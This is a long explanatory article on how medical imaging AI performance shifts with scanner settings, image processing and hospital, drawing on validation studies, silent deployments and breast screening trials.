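When dental X-ray software gives the same result on the same file, that is only limited reassurance. The review *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* points out that this repeatability does not show whether the result would hold for a second X-ray of the same tooth, taken with a different sensor or exposure. None of the studies it covered had tested that. A difference in how staff acquire or process an image can change the result through the following steps.

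An X-ray detector effectively counts photons, so a higher dose gives a less noisy image. The random variation in a count of N photons is about √N, which makes the relative noise about 1/√N. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, found Siemens mammography systems in the UK set to between 80% and 150% of the standard dose. Other things being equal, relative photon noise is about 12% higher at 80% of the standard dose and about 18% lower at 150%.

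The machine then corrects for defective detector elements and uneven sensitivity, producing what manufacturers call the "for processing" image. According to *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, this image contains many more contrast levels than a person can see. The manufacturer's software therefore compresses the range, adjusts local contrast, and may sharpen the image or reduce its noise. This produces the "for presentation" image that radiologists look at. Mammography AI generally uses this version too, because hospitals seldom keep the unprocessed one for long. In CT, the reconstruction kernel has a comparable effect.

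Sharpening changes the pixel values the network receives. Four neighbouring pixels at the edge of a nodule might have the values 100, 100, 120 and 120. A simple sharpening filter multiplies each pixel by 1.5 and subtracts a quarter of each neighbour, which changes the two middle values to 95 and 125. The edge looks slightly crisper to a radiologist. A kernel in the network's first layer might detect edges by subtracting each pixel from the next, and its output here would rise from 20 to 30. Later layers combine thousands of such values, so the final score may rise, fall or stay about the same, and the developer usually has to run the network to find out which.

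In the last step, the device compares the score with a threshold. Suppose that a screening device's scores for healthy women follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The manufacturer sets the threshold at 1.645, which 5% of healthy women exceed. An upgrade to the mammography machine's processing then raises every score by 0.5. Healthy women whose old scores were above 1.145 now exceed the threshold, so false alarms increase from 50 to 126 per 1,000 healthy women. If a healthy woman's score rose from 1.5 to 2.0, the clinic would now recall her for more tests even though her body had not changed.

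If women with cancer have an average score of 2.5 and the same spread, the upgrade also raises sensitivity, from 80% to 91%. A change of 0.5 in the other direction would reduce the false alarm rate to 1.6% and sensitivity to 64%. The AUC is 0.96 in all three cases because the ranking of the women never changes. Real upgrades have caused such threshold failures in breast screening.

If an upgrade moves every score by the same amount, the manufacturer can fix the problem by moving the threshold to match. Uneven changes are harder to fix. Suppose the upgrade raises scores by one standard deviation in the half of healthy women who have dense breasts and does not affect the others. A new threshold of about 2.34 brings the overall false-alarm rate back to its pre-upgrade 5%, but the rate is then 9% in women with dense breasts and 1% in the rest.

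### Processing or scanning the same patients again

CT is well suited to this experiment, because a technician can reconstruct one scan several times without exposing the patient to more radiation. Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, did this for 300 people in a lung screening programme in Tianjin, China. A commercial device analyzed each scan at four settings. It had to determine whether the scan contained a nodule that would decide the person's follow-up. The researchers defined this as the non-calcified nodule with the largest solid part, if that part was at least 30 cubic millimetres. Two radiologists agreed on the reference answers and found such a nodule in 111 people.

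| Reconstruction kernel and slice thickness | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans flagged, of 300 | Correct nodule type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-soft, 1 mm | 77.5% | 87.3% | 110 | 50 of 57 |
| Sharp, 1 mm | 31.5% | 91.0% | 52 | 11 of 62 |
| Soft, 2 mm | 74.8% | 85.7% | 110 | 32 of 53 |
| Medium-soft, 2 mm | 74.8% | 85.2% | 111 | 43 of 55 |

Changing from the medium-soft to the sharp kernel reduced the number of flagged scans from 110 to 52. At least 58 people therefore got a different result from the same scan, and more did if any scans went from unflagged to flagged.

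The device still found most of the radiologists' nodules, 87% with the medium-soft kernel and 82% with the sharp one, a difference that could be due to chance. But it classifies each nodule partly by brightness and texture, and with the sharp kernel it usually got the type wrong. In one 69-year-old woman, it correctly labelled a nodule as solid on both medium-soft versions, but labelled it as calcified on the sharp version and nonsolid on the soft one. A nodule with either wrong label no longer counts towards follow-up.

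The two 2 mm settings show how an average can hide this. The device had the same sensitivity at both, but it classified 60% of the matched nodules correctly with one kernel and 78% with the other.

The study covered one device and one scanner model, and its reference was the radiologists' judgement rather than a biopsy. The radiologists had searched for nodules on medium-soft images, which may have favoured that setting. The sharp kernel was still a realistic choice, because the programme's own protocol used it to measure nodule volume. The vendor is listed among the researchers' affiliations, which makes a result this unfavourable to the device more believable.

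Scanning a patient twice is a more realistic test, because position, breathing and noise also change. *Deep learning models for deriving optimised measures of fat and muscle mass* applied 19 models to repeated MRI scans of the same people. For one class of fat, a person's measurements typically varied by about 4% between scans. For another, they varied by about 10% with convolutional networks and 14% with transformers, a newer design. At 10%, about one pair of scans in six would differ by more than 20%, enough for a doctor to think a treatment was working. The variation was under 2% for one class of muscle and over 20% for another, so a single repeatability figure for the software would be a poor guide to any one measurement.

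A score can vary without changing the result. In *Autonomous robotic ultrasound scanning system*, a robot, experts and non-experts repeatedly scanned the same benign lesion. Even for the robot's images, the most consistent group, the standard deviation of the AI model's probability of cancer was 29% of the average. But the average was only about 1%, and every set of images was classified correctly. The same relative variation in a patient close to the threshold could easily change the classification.

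Studies of routine images are larger but cannot separate the effects of image acquisition from those of the patient. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared an AI model with radiologists on existing screening mammograms. AuntMinnie's article *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in X-ray exposure was associated with a 4.5% fall in the AI's specificity and no significant fall in the radiologists'. Machines use more exposure for thick or dense breasts, so breast thickness or density may explain part of the AI's fall. It is less likely that those images were harder for everyone, because the radiologists' specificity did not fall significantly.

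### Decision region analysis

Reprocessing tests a device only on changes that the experimenter thought of. Researchers at the FDA have tried to use an ordinary test set to learn what a model does with images unlike any in the set. In *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) create artificial images by blending real ones.

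1. They pick three X-rays of patients with the same diagnosis, sex, race and age group.
2. They blend them pixel by pixel in many different proportions. If one pixel has the values 100, 140 and 60 in the three images and the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, the blended value is 104.
3. They run the model on every blend and record the share that it assigns to each class.
4. They repeat this for 50 triplets in each patient group and average the shares.

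If the model treated the classes evenly, it would label blends of images from three COVID-positive patients as positive about as often as it labeled blends from three negative patients as negative. A clear imbalance indicates what the researchers call a preferred class.

To test the method, the researchers trained models on chest X-rays of Black and white patients in their forties or sixties and withheld patients of all other races and ages. The models predicted COVID status, sex, race and age group, mostly tasks with no clinical purpose. On patients like those in training, accuracy for COVID was almost equal, at 64.1% for negative patients and 63.8% for positive ones, but the blends revealed a bias toward predicting "negative". On the withheld patients, accuracy was 75.7% for negative patients and only 57.2% for positive ones. Overall AUC did not fall substantially, so AUC alone would not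 have revealed the change.

The prediction also held for sex: accuracy on the withheld patients was 91.5% for women, the preferred class, and 80.4% for men. When patients belonged to a race missing from training, the models labelled 71% of them white, again the preferred class. The method did less well when only one characteristic was new. Among patients from the withheld age groups, the models were no more accurate for white patients than for Black patients, despite the preference for "white".

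Burgon and colleagues used one network design and one image archive, and they don't know what determines which class a model prefers. An image blended from three chests could not come from a real patient. The method indicates the likely direction of errors on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't provide an error rate or a way to rank two devices. If the woman's image were unfamiliar to a model that prefers "no finding", her doctor would have a reason to distrust that answer but could not calculate how likely it was to be wrong.

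### How often patients meet such changes

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the changes. The 58 changed results in Tianjin show what happens when a hospital switches from one particular kernel to another. The number of patients affected in practice depends on how often hospitals make such switches and how many patients have scores near the threshold.

Between January 2023 and February 2024, Mackenzie and colleagues audited the settings of 498 mammography systems used for breast screening across the UK. Two to seven software versions were in use on each of the seven machine models. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines each used different processing settings. Only about a third of the Siemens systems used the standard dose. One physics department's records for 26 Hologic machines since 2011 show two to six software versions in use at any one time.

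On one machine, staff X-rayed the same plastic test object before and after a processing update, five months apart, and the second image had noticeably higher contrast. Other updates probably did not affect the images, and the manufacturers' notes do not always make clear which ones did. Mackenzie and colleagues did not run any AI software on the images, so the audit shows how much the inputs vary but not how many results would change. A hospital could find out by applying the old and new processing to the same unprocessed mammograms and counting the women whose AI result differs, but it would first have to start keeping the unprocessed images.

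## Validation studies at other hospitals

In external validation, investigators usually run the locked software on past images from hospitals outside the training data and compare its accuracy with the developer's figure. These hospitals may differ from the developer's hospital in scanners, settings, patients and record-keeping all at once. External validation measures the combined effect of these differences, whereas an experiment can change one setting and keep the patients the same.

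The result of a validation study depends heavily on how the investigators choose the threshold and the patients. If they pick a new threshold after seeing the new hospital's scores, they measure how well the device could perform there after adjustment, not how well it would perform with its original threshold. If they include only patients with obvious disease and healthy volunteers, the device will look better than it would on patients who are difficult to diagnose.

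If a device's measured performance at a new hospital is lower than the developer's figure, the device may do worse at that hospital, or the developer's figure may have been too high for any hospital.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that a developer's performance figure can be too high for other hospitals. They trained a model on chest X-rays from two hospitals, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai in New York. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network, which had supplied no training data.

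Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). If someone picks a random patient with pneumonia and a random patient without it from the combined collection, about 73% of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A network that recognizes the hospital can rank all those pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861.

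A second network, trained only to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right. But cropping out the marker would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

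The researchers then varied the imbalance deliberately. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and trained a new network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

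The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on patients from the two training hospitals, but its scores in Indiana did not improve. They may have fallen, but this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

Most of the fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 arose because the first figure pooled patients from two hospitals, although the fall is often quoted as a loss of accuracy at a new hospital. The original network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, so it ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital. The 0.931 overstated how well the network ranked patients within any one of the three hospitals, because it also counted comparisons between Mount Sinai patients and NIH patients, which a doctor at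 a single hospital never has to make.

Training on images from a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those in the emergency department every time, partly because the two departments used different makes of machine. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so the make of machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

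### How often accuracy falls

A 2022 review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng covered 86 deep learning algorithms for radiology. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in this review, 81% of the algorithms were less accurate on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. The 81% is weaker evidence of a real decline than it seems, because sampling error alone would lower measured accuracy for about half of the algorithms even if their true accuracy did not change between hospitals. The large losses are stronger evidence, though small external datasets could account for some of them.

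Suleman and colleagues searched for CT and MRI studies published between January 2022 and June 2025 that reported both internal and external results. They screened 318 titles, rejected 211 for lack of external validation, and ended up with six studies. Four of the six gave sensitivity and specificity in both settings:

| Images | Sensitivity, internal to external | Specificity, internal to external |
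|---|---|---|
| Chest CT (COVID-19 or influenza) | 87.9% to 83.4% | 87.2% to 91.2% |
| Prostate MRI | 96% to 95% | 68% to 67% |
| Nasopharynx MRI | 79.5% to 74.3% | 91% to 92.8% |
| Neck CT (fractures) | 85% to 86% | 94% to 70% |

The review's data support a weaker conclusion than its headline finding that specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%. Specificity rose in two of the four studies, and external sensitivity was above 85% in only two. The median fall in AUC, about 0.03, probably describes these studies better than the 24-point drop in specificity. The review also calls for some caution because its table mistakenly gives the purpose of the nasopharynx study as detecting prostate cancer.

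The 24-point loss in specificity comes from the neck fracture study, which according to the review had 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without. With only 50 patients without a fracture, a specificity of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%, so the loss was real but its size is uncertain. The external patients were older people with injuries, whose worn or deformed vertebrae may resemble fractures. A badly placed threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because if scores had risen for everyone, sensitivity would have increased along with the false alarms, and sensitivity hardly changed.

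A different neck fracture detector, an FDA-cleared device from Aidoc, had the opposite problem of missing fractures. Its sensitivity was about 89.8% in one large study and about 54.9% in a later evaluation under real-world conditions, both cited by Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues (2025) in *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*. So a hospital can't assume that a device's errors on new patients will mostly be false alarms.

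Changing the training data can reduce the loss of performance on external data. In one of the six studies in the review by Suleman and colleagues, which concerned multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI, the developers added artificial lesions created by a second neural network to the training images. The external AUC was 0.933 with the artificial lesions and 0.836 without them. External validation has become more common, at least in gastroenterology. However, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, still find too few studies that check calibration or accuracy under distribution shift.

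### A pancreatic cancer network in Taiwan and the United States

Pancreatic cancer is usually found late, and CT misses about 40% of tumours smaller than 2 cm, so a device that found small tumours would be especially valuable. In *Deep learning to distinguish pancreatic cancer tissue from non-cancerous pancreatic tissue*, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CT scans from a Taiwanese centre and tested it on two further sets of Taiwanese patients and one set of US patients.

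The software divided the image of the pancreas into small patches, and the network classified each patch as cancerous or not. The software reported cancer if the share of patches classified as cancerous exceeded a cutoff that the researchers had set using the development data.

| | Taiwan, first set | Taiwan, second set | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with and without cancer | 75 and 64 | 101 and 88 | 281 and 82 |
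| AUC | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Sensitivity | 97.3% | 99.0% | 79.0% |
| Specificity | 100% | 98.9% | 97.6% |

An AUC of 0.920 would still be good for most imaging devices, and specificity barely changed. But sensitivity fell, with the network missing about 59 of the 281 American cancers, compared with three of 176 in Taiwan. For tumours smaller than 2 cm, sensitivity fell from 92.1% in the two Taiwanese sets combined to 63.1% in the American one, so the share of small tumours missed rose from about 8% to 37%.

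A patient with a small tumour has the most to gain from the device, but none of the overall figures shows that it works less well for her. The AUC groups her with patients whose tumours are large and easy to rank above a healthy pancreas. The overall sensitivity of 79% overstates the chance that the device will detect her tumour. If a quarter of the American tumours were small, the network would have detected about 84% of the rest. A hospital with a higher proportion of large tumours would report a higher overall sensitivity even if the device were no better at detecting small ones.

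The patch method may explain why detection fell most for small tumours. A large tumour fills many patches, so the network can misclassify several and the share classified as tumour can still exceed the cutoff. A small tumour fills only a few, so one or two errors can change the result. Anything that makes the network slightly worse at classifying patches will therefore make it miss small tumours first.

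Why the network did worse on the American patients is unknown. The paper's subtitle describes the American test as "cross-racial external validation", but these patients were also scanned at different hospitals, on different equipment. According to Ridley (2020), in *AI can aid radiologists in detecting pancreatic cancer*, the network did well on patients of a range of ethnicities. The Taiwanese test images came from six scanners made by four manufacturers, but that variety was not enough to reveal the weakness. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the American figure is well below the confidence interval of about 79% to 97% for the 92.1% result (35 of 38 small tumours).

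RSNA's *AI Helps Detect Pancreatic Cancer* describes a later tool from the Taiwanese group, which was tested on 1,473 CT scans from institutions across Taiwan. Its overall sensitivity was about 90% both locally and nationwide. For tumours under 2 cm, Hospital Healthcare reports a sensitivity of 87.5% locally and 74.7% nationwide. This difference could be due to chance, because the local figure has a confidence interval of 67.6% to 97.3%, which is what detecting 21 of 24 tumours would produce.

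Newer networks have done well in larger tests. In *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), an international study, an AI system had an AUC of 0.92 in 1,130 patients whose scans the organizers had kept from the developers. In a subset of 391 patients, its AUC was 0.92, against an average of 0.88 for 68 radiologists. Two other networks, one for scans with contrast dye and one for scans without, matched or exceeded six readers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI models match physicians in pancreatic cancer detection on CT*. On scans without dye, the advantage was largest for tumours of 20 mm or less. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, with 2,251 patients and external validation at several centres. A network can therefore do well on small tumours, but a hospital has to ask for its results on them, because networks with the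 same overall AUC of 0.92 can differ widely in how well they detect small tumours.

### A mammography network that transferred well

Tumour size can also make a model's transfer to another hospital look more successful than it was. In *Validation of a deep learning mammography model in a population*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) took a network trained on American and British mammograms and tested it, without further training, on 2,533 cases from a hospital in China. Its AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.90 in an American competition.

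Few women in China had screening mammograms, so most of the Chinese patients had come to hospital with symptoms, and 64% of their cancers were larger than 2 cm. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the Chinese cases to resemble the mix of tumour sizes in American screening, the AUC was 0.90, the same as in the competition. Performance was somewhat lower on dense breasts (0.914) than on others (0.946), much as in the American data.

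This is good evidence that a network can keep its ability to rank patients across continents. Most of the researchers worked for the company that developed the network, which gave them an interest in a favourable result, but they made the correction that lowered their headline figure. They did not test whether an operating threshold chosen on American data would have worked in China. The training images came from three collections and included both film and digital mammograms. The researchers suggest this variety helped.

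### Vision-language models on chest X-rays

Some newer systems, called vision-language models, take an image and a question in words and answer in words. They often return only "present" or "absent", with no score that a hospital could recalibrate. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (August 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues tested three such models on X-rays from American intensive-care patients, American outpatients and a regional hospital in Spain. They asked about six findings, including fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung, and collected more than 345,000 answers.

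For two of the models, MedGemma and CheXagent, the researchers made 36 comparisons of error rates, covering each finding and each pair of institutions. The false-positive rate differed significantly in 23 of them and the false-negative rate in 24. CheXagent's false-positive rate for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, was 56 percentage points higher in the intensive-care population than in the outpatients. The model missed 8% to 44% of cases in the intensive-care population, depending on the finding, but in the Spanish data it missed every recorded case of five of the six findings.

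MedGemma reported no findings in 21,862 judgments on the Spanish X-rays. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this, because each of the six findings was present in at most 9.3% of those X-rays. A model that always answers "absent" is therefore right more than 90% of the time for each finding. The third model, LLaVA-Med, answered "absent" for every image when asked for a description and "present" for every image when asked a yes/no question.

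The reference labels came from software that extracted findings from radiologists' reports, and the three collections used different software. When a medical imaging researcher labelled 150 of the studies independently, agreement with them was only moderate. Some of the differences between institutions are therefore probably due to differences in labelling. Labelling can't explain all of them, because the two models answered the same questions about the same images, yet only 6 of the 17 comparisons in which at least one model's false-positive rate differed significantly between institutions were significant for both. The results also depend on the wording of the prompt, so they measure each model as the researchers used it.

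Yu and colleagues also examined how well a hospital could have predicted MedGemma's agreement with its records. Based on results at the other two institutions, it would have expected agreement on 97.0% of judgments in the intensive-care population, but the actual figure was 60.2%. With 200 labelled local judgments, a simple statistical method reduced the average gap between estimated and actual agreement from 37 to 8 percentage points. Its 95% intervals were still too narrow, containing the later result in 87.0% of cases overall and 78.2% in the intensive-care population. The method also gives the same estimate for every patient at a hospital who receives the same answer about the same finding.

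### The range to expect at a new hospital

A hospital that has not tested a device can still learn from how its performance varied among hospitals that have. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the confidence interval in a validation report covers only sampling error within a single population. The interval therefore does not describe the variation among hospitals.

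Suppose investigators test a cancer detector on 100 cancers at each of ten hospitals. The mean sensitivity is 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across hospitals. Part of that spread is sampling error. With 100 cancers and a true sensitivity of 0.90, sampling error alone produces a standard deviation of √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100), or 0.03. Variances add, so the hospitals' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.03²), or 0.04.

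If the true sensitivities follow a normal distribution, about 95% of hospitals lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean:

0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.04 = 0.82 to 0.98

This is a prediction interval for the sensitivity at a new hospital. The confidence interval for the mean sensitivity across the ten hospitals is much narrower, roughly 0.87 to 0.93. Testing at 1,000 hospitals would shrink the confidence interval almost to a point, but the prediction interval would stay about as wide because sensitivity would still vary between hospitals.

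The calculation is somewhat optimistic because it treats the mean and standard deviation as known, although ten hospitals give only a rough estimate of either. The normal curve also fits poorly near 100%. The same calculation on the log-odds scale, which cannot produce a sensitivity above 100%, gives an interval of about 79% to 96%. More importantly, the prediction holds only if the new hospital resembles the ten as much as they resemble one another. Results from ten university hospitals with recent scanners provide little basis for predicting how the device will perform at a rural clinic with an old one. Tests on stored images also cannot show how staff will use the device in practice.

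The interval describes a hospital's average, so an individual patient's chance of detection can be far outside it. Suppose the new hospital's sensitivity is 0.90, in the middle of the predicted range, and a fifth of its cancers are small. If the device detects 63% of the small cancers, as the pancreatic network did in the United States, it detects about 97% of the others.

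## Observation of devices in clinical use

Stored images are often several years old when researchers test a device on them. By then the hospital may have bought new machines, and its radiologists may have become more or less likely to call patients back. Researchers can detect such changes by running the device on patients as they arrive, but at first they do not know which of the device's answers are right.

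In a silent study, the device analyses each new image, but the doctors treating the patient do not see its output. In other studies, doctors use the device, and researchers measure how well the doctors perform with it.

### Google's mammography software in the NHS

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software on stored mammograms and then in a silent study. In the UK's screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram and a panel settles disagreements. The researchers, many of whom work for Google, wanted to know whether the software could replace the second reader.

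The stored mammograms came from 115,973 women at five National Health Service (NHS) screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The software detected 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%. The software's specificity was 94.3% and the reader's was 95.2%, a difference within the five-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, probably including some that were not visible on the original mammogram. When they counted only the cancers found by that screening, the software's sensitivity was 91.3%. A hospital comparing two devices therefore has to check how long each study followed its patients.

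The software also flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers, which are found between screening visits. It marked the correct breast in 88% of those cases but the cancer itself in only 58%, so some of these detections might not have led a doctor to the tumour.

Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparities between the software and the first reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. The evidence is thin for small groups; women of mixed ethnicity, for example, had only 21 cancers in total. The make and model of the machine did matter. The software would have recalled 6.3% of women for more tests when the image came from an older Hologic model, and 10.9% when it came from a newer one. The comparison is not controlled, because different women were imaged on the two models, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

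The silent study ran at 12 sites of two London services between November 2023 and February 2024 and included 9,266 of 10,878 cases. Automatic checks excluded women with breast implants, missing or extra views, or other non-standard examinations, so the results do not apply to them. The researchers had set a threshold for each service using historical mammograms, and after about two weeks they reviewed the recall rates. The software's recall rate is the share of women it would have recalled.

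| | First reader, initial threshold | Software, initial threshold | First reader, new threshold | Software, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The researchers wanted the software to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. They raised both thresholds, which brought the software to that limit at Service 1 but left its recall rate at Service 2 more than five points above the first reader's.

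The software still ranked the images well, with an AUC, calculated for each breast separately, of 0.98 in both the stored and the new mammograms. But the threshold was in the wrong place, much as it was in the simulated upgrade that raised every woman's score. A healthy woman whose score fell between the old and new thresholds would have had a positive result in December and a negative one in January. The study was silent, so no woman was called back because of the software.

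The new mammograms were taken about eight years after those used to set the original thresholds. By then the services had introduced the newer Hologic model, and human readers had become more specific, especially at Service 2. The mix of patients also varied, with more cancers after the adjustment than before it. Kelly and colleagues attribute a doubling of the recall rate to the change of machine. The difference between the two Hologic models in the older data supports this explanation, but the effect of the machine cannot be isolated from the other changes using the London figures.

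The researchers noticed the problem through the recall rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer. At Service 1, the software flagged about 153 of the first 1,358 women, compared with a target of about 79. An excess that large is obvious within a fortnight. Only about ten of those women would have had cancer. If the software's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%, it would have missed two cancers instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

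In an earlier Scottish study, *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance in breast cancer screening* (2023), de Vries and colleagues reported a similar failure with a different cause, a software upgrade on the mammography equipment that changed how many women an AI would recall. Kelly and colleagues cite that paper to warn against assuming that one threshold will work for every deployment. They expect that a new threshold can correct for moderate changes in how machines produce the image, but that larger changes may require retraining the AI.

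### Brain haemorrhages that triage software missed

Triage software for head CT looks for bleeding inside the skull and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) describes running one such product, made by Aidoc, silently for three months on emergency scans in Geneva. The study compared both the software's output and the first reports of residents, who are radiologists in training, with the senior radiologist's final report.

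Of 331 haemorrhages, the software detected 84.0% and the residents 96.4%. The software's specificity was also lower, at 94.4% compared with 99.6%. It missed 53 haemorrhages:

| Where the blood was | Missed | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Under the brain's outer membrane (subdural) | 27 | 19 fresh bleeds 2–5 mm thick, mainly along folds of the membrane, and 8 older ones |
| In the fluid space around the brain (subarachnoid) | 15 | Confined to a small area |
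| In the brain tissue | 7 | 2–5 mm |
| In several of these places | 3 | Mixed types |
| Between the membrane and the skull (epidural) | 1 | 4 mm |

The software detected 95.2% of cases with bleeding at several sites but only 69.2% of those with bleeding at one. Cases with several sites are easier to detect because finding any one of them makes the result positive. The software also detected only four of the 12 older subdural bleeds, probably because old blood is less bright on CT than fresh blood.

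Across all patients, 3.0% of the software's "no haemorrhage" results were wrong, but the error rate depended heavily on why the patient had the scan. The paper's figures imply a rate of about 4.9% for patients whose doctors suspected a haemorrhage, and about 0.6% for those with a suspected blockage of the brain's blood supply. Haemorrhages were more common in the first group, and the software missed a larger share of them. The 0.6% is imprecise because it comes from only about four missed cases. Even so, the 3.0% is a poor guide for a doctor whose patient has just hit his head.

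A radiologist reads every scan regardless of the triage software's result, so a bleed that the software misses may only mean that the scan waits its normal turn. The missed bleeds may also be mild. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 haemorrhages that a commercial product missed after head injuries. Ten were in the mildest grade of a severity scale, and the patient with the eleventh went home after four days without an operation. In Geneva, triage software also detected six of the 12 haemorrhages that residents had missed.

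Hospitals cannot assume that another product, or the same one elsewhere, will do equally well. Pedrini and colleagues list five earlier studies of the Aidoc software, which found sensitivities from 68.2% to 92.3%. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared three products in Stockholm on the same 3,902 stored scans, using the vendors' default thresholds. Aidoc's product detected 90.3% of the haemorrhages, while the other two, whose vendors asked to remain anonymous, detected 61.4% and 63.6%. All three have FDA clearance. The sensitivities may be slightly too high, because the researchers re-examined a scan only if a radiologist or one of the products had flagged it, so a bleed that they all missed would have counted as a healthy scan. That could not account for a gap of more than 25 points between products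 tested on identical scans.

### Screening programmes that use AI

The most favourable evidence comes from breast screening, where large studies have followed radiologists using AI in their daily work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used software from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers.

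The software tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed a "safety net" alert only if the radiologist had already judged the examination unsuspicious. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. The second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

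Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures are adjusted. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged "normal", which left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the radiologists involved and the software's tag. When they tested the method on a placebo comparison, in which the AI could have had no effect, it found a difference of only 0.8%. The correction is therefore credible, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it, since the unadjusted rates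 were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it.

MASAI, a trial in Sweden's screening programme, avoids this problem because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The AI-supported group had 53,043 women and the double-reading group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

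*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload fell by 44.2%. Finding more cancers does not prove a benefit, because some might never have caused harm, so the final analysis compared interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. The trial showed, as intended, that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

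Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, at the same specificity of 98.5%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). This is good evidence that a programme organized like Sweden's can use AI to find more cancers with much less work. Even with AI, about one cancer in five was found only between screening visits.

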